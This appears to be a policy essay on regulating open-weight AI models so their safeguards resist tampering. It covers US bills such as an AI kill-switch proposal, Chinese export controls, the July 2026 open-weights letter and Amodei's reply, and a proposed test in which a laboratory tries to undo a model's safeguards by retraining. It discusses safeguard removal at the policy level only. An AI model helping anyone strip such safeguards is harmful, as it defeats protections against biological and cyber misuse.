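Congress has considered several bills in 2026, but none would clearly require tamper resistance. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft covering frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If the law required protection, the developer in the earlier example would lose more from eight days of fines at that rate than from protecting its model.

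The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. That would probably have blocked another state law like SB 1047, because a durable safeguard has to be built in before release. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, so a state could still require more than Congress did.

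The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer. Unless the final text made an exception for such copies, the bill could effectively ban publishing the weights of the models it covers, with or without tamper-resistant safeguards.

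Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for frontier safety legislation. But the law firm considers the outcome uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

### China

TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published an AI safety framework in September 2024. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, a form of pretraining data filtering. A second version, published in September 2025, paid more attention to open models, including the danger that flaws in one will spread to models built on it. Both versions are guidance, and neither sets a test of resistance to fine-tuning.

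In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article relied on unnamed sources and reported no decision.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described this as a proposal on 3 December. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). *China won’t stop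 its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that developers could build models just under the parameter limit. Because the draft exempts technology that is already public, developers also have a reason to publish quickly.

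The licence may be easy to get. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. The state newspaper Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes this as immediate approval upon filing. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns companies not to treat these concessions as exemptions yet. If the final rules keep the concessions, the government will have a record of each release but will stop few.

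The proposed ban on exporting certain hacking technology may have more effect on what the weights contain. It covers AI that generates malicious code, meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship.

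This is the best available evidence that a government can get developers to limit their models, even with a draft. It isn't conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to be cautious. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August. The draft also doesn't appear to require that a skill stay lost after retraining.

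Tech Policy Press suggests that if Beijing became more worried about biological weapons, it might require specific measures, such as removing key information from training data, rather than ban open releases. Chinese developers could then keep the international users they gained through open releases.

### Whom a national rule binds

If the United States had required its developers to protect their open models in November 2026, the rule would have covered Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro or the three other Chinese models ranked above Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index. If those Chinese models were also at least as useful to attackers as the American ones, American developers would have lost customers without attacks becoming any harder.

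David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, similarly objects to any AI regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States, because China "will not adopt the same constraints".

China's recent actions weaken that prediction somewhat, but its constraints have a different purpose. Beijing wants to control which technology leaves the country and to keep others from using it against Chinese systems. It could approve the export of a model with too much knowledge of virology, or block a harmless one for commercial reasons. The objection also depends on how much the rule would hurt American developers. They would lose few customers over a narrow biology filter, even if no Chinese developer used one.

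A rule based on where a company offers its model, like the EU's, also covers foreign developers. But a developer can write a licence that excludes European users and leave the model online. Tencent did this with several earlier Hunyuan models, whose licences exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. A European company with lawyers will respect such a licence, but it won't stop someone planning an attack from downloading the model.

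### Four ways to apply pressure

Governments could put duties on developers, companies that host models, or businesses that use them, or they could refuse to buy unprotected models. The entries in this table are inferences, because no government has used any of these four options to require tamper resistance.

| Lever | Who would have to comply | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Domestic developers, and foreign ones with business to lose | Download foreign models or older unprotected ones |
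| Duties on hosting platforms and clouds | Major download sites and companies that rent out computing | Use foreign sites, direct file sharing or private hardware |
| Limits on commercial use of foreign models | Law-abiding businesses | Private and criminal users can ignore them |
| Public procurement | Companies that want government contracts | Everyone outside government can use anything |

A duty on developers is the only one of the four that directly puts a safeguard in the weights, and it applies before anyone has a copy. It works best on companies with assets or customers in the country that imposes it, and an anonymous group that publishes a modified version of a model has neither.

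If Hugging Face alone rejected unprotected models, its competitors could still host them. A legal duty on platforms could solve this by making its domestic competitors reject them too, but ModelScope in China would not have to. Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, which few people can run at home. The law could require a cloud company to stop offering an unprotected model as a service, but the company may not know which model a customer has loaded onto rented chips. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' private work, which would upset the banks and hospitals that choose open models for privacy.

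According to The State of AI, published weights don't pass through ports as chips do, and no one can switch them off like an online service. A legal duty on platforms could slow the spread of a new model but could not recall one already released.

Limits on commercial use would do the least to prevent misuse and would mainly affect developers' incentives. If American businesses could use only models that passed a tampering test, whatever their country of origin, developers of protected models would no longer lose those customers to unprotected rivals. Moonshot would also have a reason to protect Kimi, though a developer that earned little from American customers would have less reason to protect its model. A ban based only on country of origin wouldn't give Moonshot that reason, because Kimi would be banned even if it were protected.

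Procurement requires the least new law, because a government can already set conditions for its suppliers. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies could ask for tamper resistance in the same way. A government also has a better reason to pay extra for it than a bank, which gains little from preventing misuse by strangers, because the government would suffer much of the harm from an attack.

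A government could require protection in the models it buys, but the developer could still sell an unprotected version to everyone else. To prevent that, the contract would have to cover every open version the company released. Companies might refuse such terms if the contract was small. Procurement therefore seems more useful for funding the first large protected model than for making protection universal.

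### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, amid reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026), and 77 three days later (PPC Land, 2026). The version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI.

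The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best argument against prohibition is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and simulate attacks. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed if one failed or someone broke into it. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

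Research on tamper resistance supports that last point, since it depends on outsiders being able to attack downloaded models. EleutherAI, which helped create the *Deep Ignorance* filters, signed the letter, so signing it doesn't imply opposition to protection. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when defenders can repair the damage afterwards, but a government that waited for a pandemic would act too late.

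Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called the ones without dangerous capabilities a public good. His strongest argument is that banning American businesses from using foreign models would not stop the people he worries about, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to be a legitimate business.

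Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

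Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if testing delayed its open competitors, and many of the letter's signatories gain from cheap open models. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya find Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warn that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. They want rules based on capability and risk rather than openness alone. Amodei's proposal partly does this, since it would also apply to closed models and he speaks favourably of exempting less capable ones.

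The two sides disagree less about protection than they appear to in public. Amodei's evaluations could include a tampering test, and a model that passed would still be open in nearly every way the signatories value. The two sides would disagree about a model that failed, because Amodei's testing proposal implies that a bad enough result should have consequences, while the signatories would probably want evidence of actual harm before anyone stopped the release.

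### Is a requirement premature?

No one has shown that a safeguard can survive determined retraining in a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law requiring one now might therefore force developers to keep their most capable models closed, or to add weak safeguards that would pass inspection. If the law required a particular method, such as filtering training data, developers might also have little reason to develop a better one.

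A performance standard avoids the last problem by specifying a result instead of a method. It would require developers to pass the kind of test they could agree on among themselves before they could legally publish weights. For example, an independent laboratory might spend up to $100,000 trying to make a model dangerous, and the model would pass if it still scored below 40 on some measure of hazard.

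| Model | Hazard as released | Hazard after the laboratory's attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no durable safeguard | 5 | 30 | Pass |
| Strong model, ordinary refusals | 5 | 60 | Fail |
| Strong model, filter that costs $100 to undo | 5 | 58 | Fail |
| Strong model, filter that costs $500,000 to undo | 5 | 35 | Pass |

Most small developers could ignore such a standard, because a weak model would pass without special protection. The standard affects only models that would be dangerous after tampering, and for those it may amount to a temporary ban on open release. Whether such a ban is premature depends on the hazard. If a model could guide a novice in making a pandemic virus, the lack of a reliable safeguard is a reason to delay publishing it. If the measured risk is small or uncertain, the same rule would deprive customers of a useful model for little benefit.

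The standard could give developers a reason to invest in better safeguards. In the earlier example, the developer's model would bring in $100 million if released openly without protection and $95 million with it, and would be worth $60 million if kept closed. Without a rule, and with no private benefit from protection, the developer releases the model unprotected and spends nothing on safeguards. Under the standard, it could spend almost $35 million on a safeguard that passed and still do better than by keeping the model closed. But if the closed model were worth $97 million, the developer would keep it closed, and customers who wanted open weights might turn to a foreign model.

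The US government has previously required a result before industry could achieve it. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975. The companies objected that the technology wasn't ready, and the government postponed the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The rule pushed the industry to adopt a technology that few drivers would have paid for voluntarily.

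An AI standard would be less effective than the car standard in some ways. Carmakers had to pass a fixed test, but a protected AI model would also face attackers looking for whatever the test left out. Foreign carmakers had to meet the standard to sell in the United States, but Americans can download a foreign model that doesn't meet one. And if someone finds an easier attack a year after a model passes, the regulator can tighten the test only for later models.

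These difficulties are a reason for governments to require tests before they set a minimum standard. They could require developers of the most capable open models to let an independent laboratory try to undo their safeguards, and to publish how much it cost. Governments could do this even if no safeguard works yet, and buyers and regulators would learn what developers can achieve at full scale. Governments could also announce that a minimum standard for biological hazards would follow, which would give developers a reason to invest in safeguards before it took effect. A minimum standard for hacking would be harder to justify, because defenders need the same skills as attackers.
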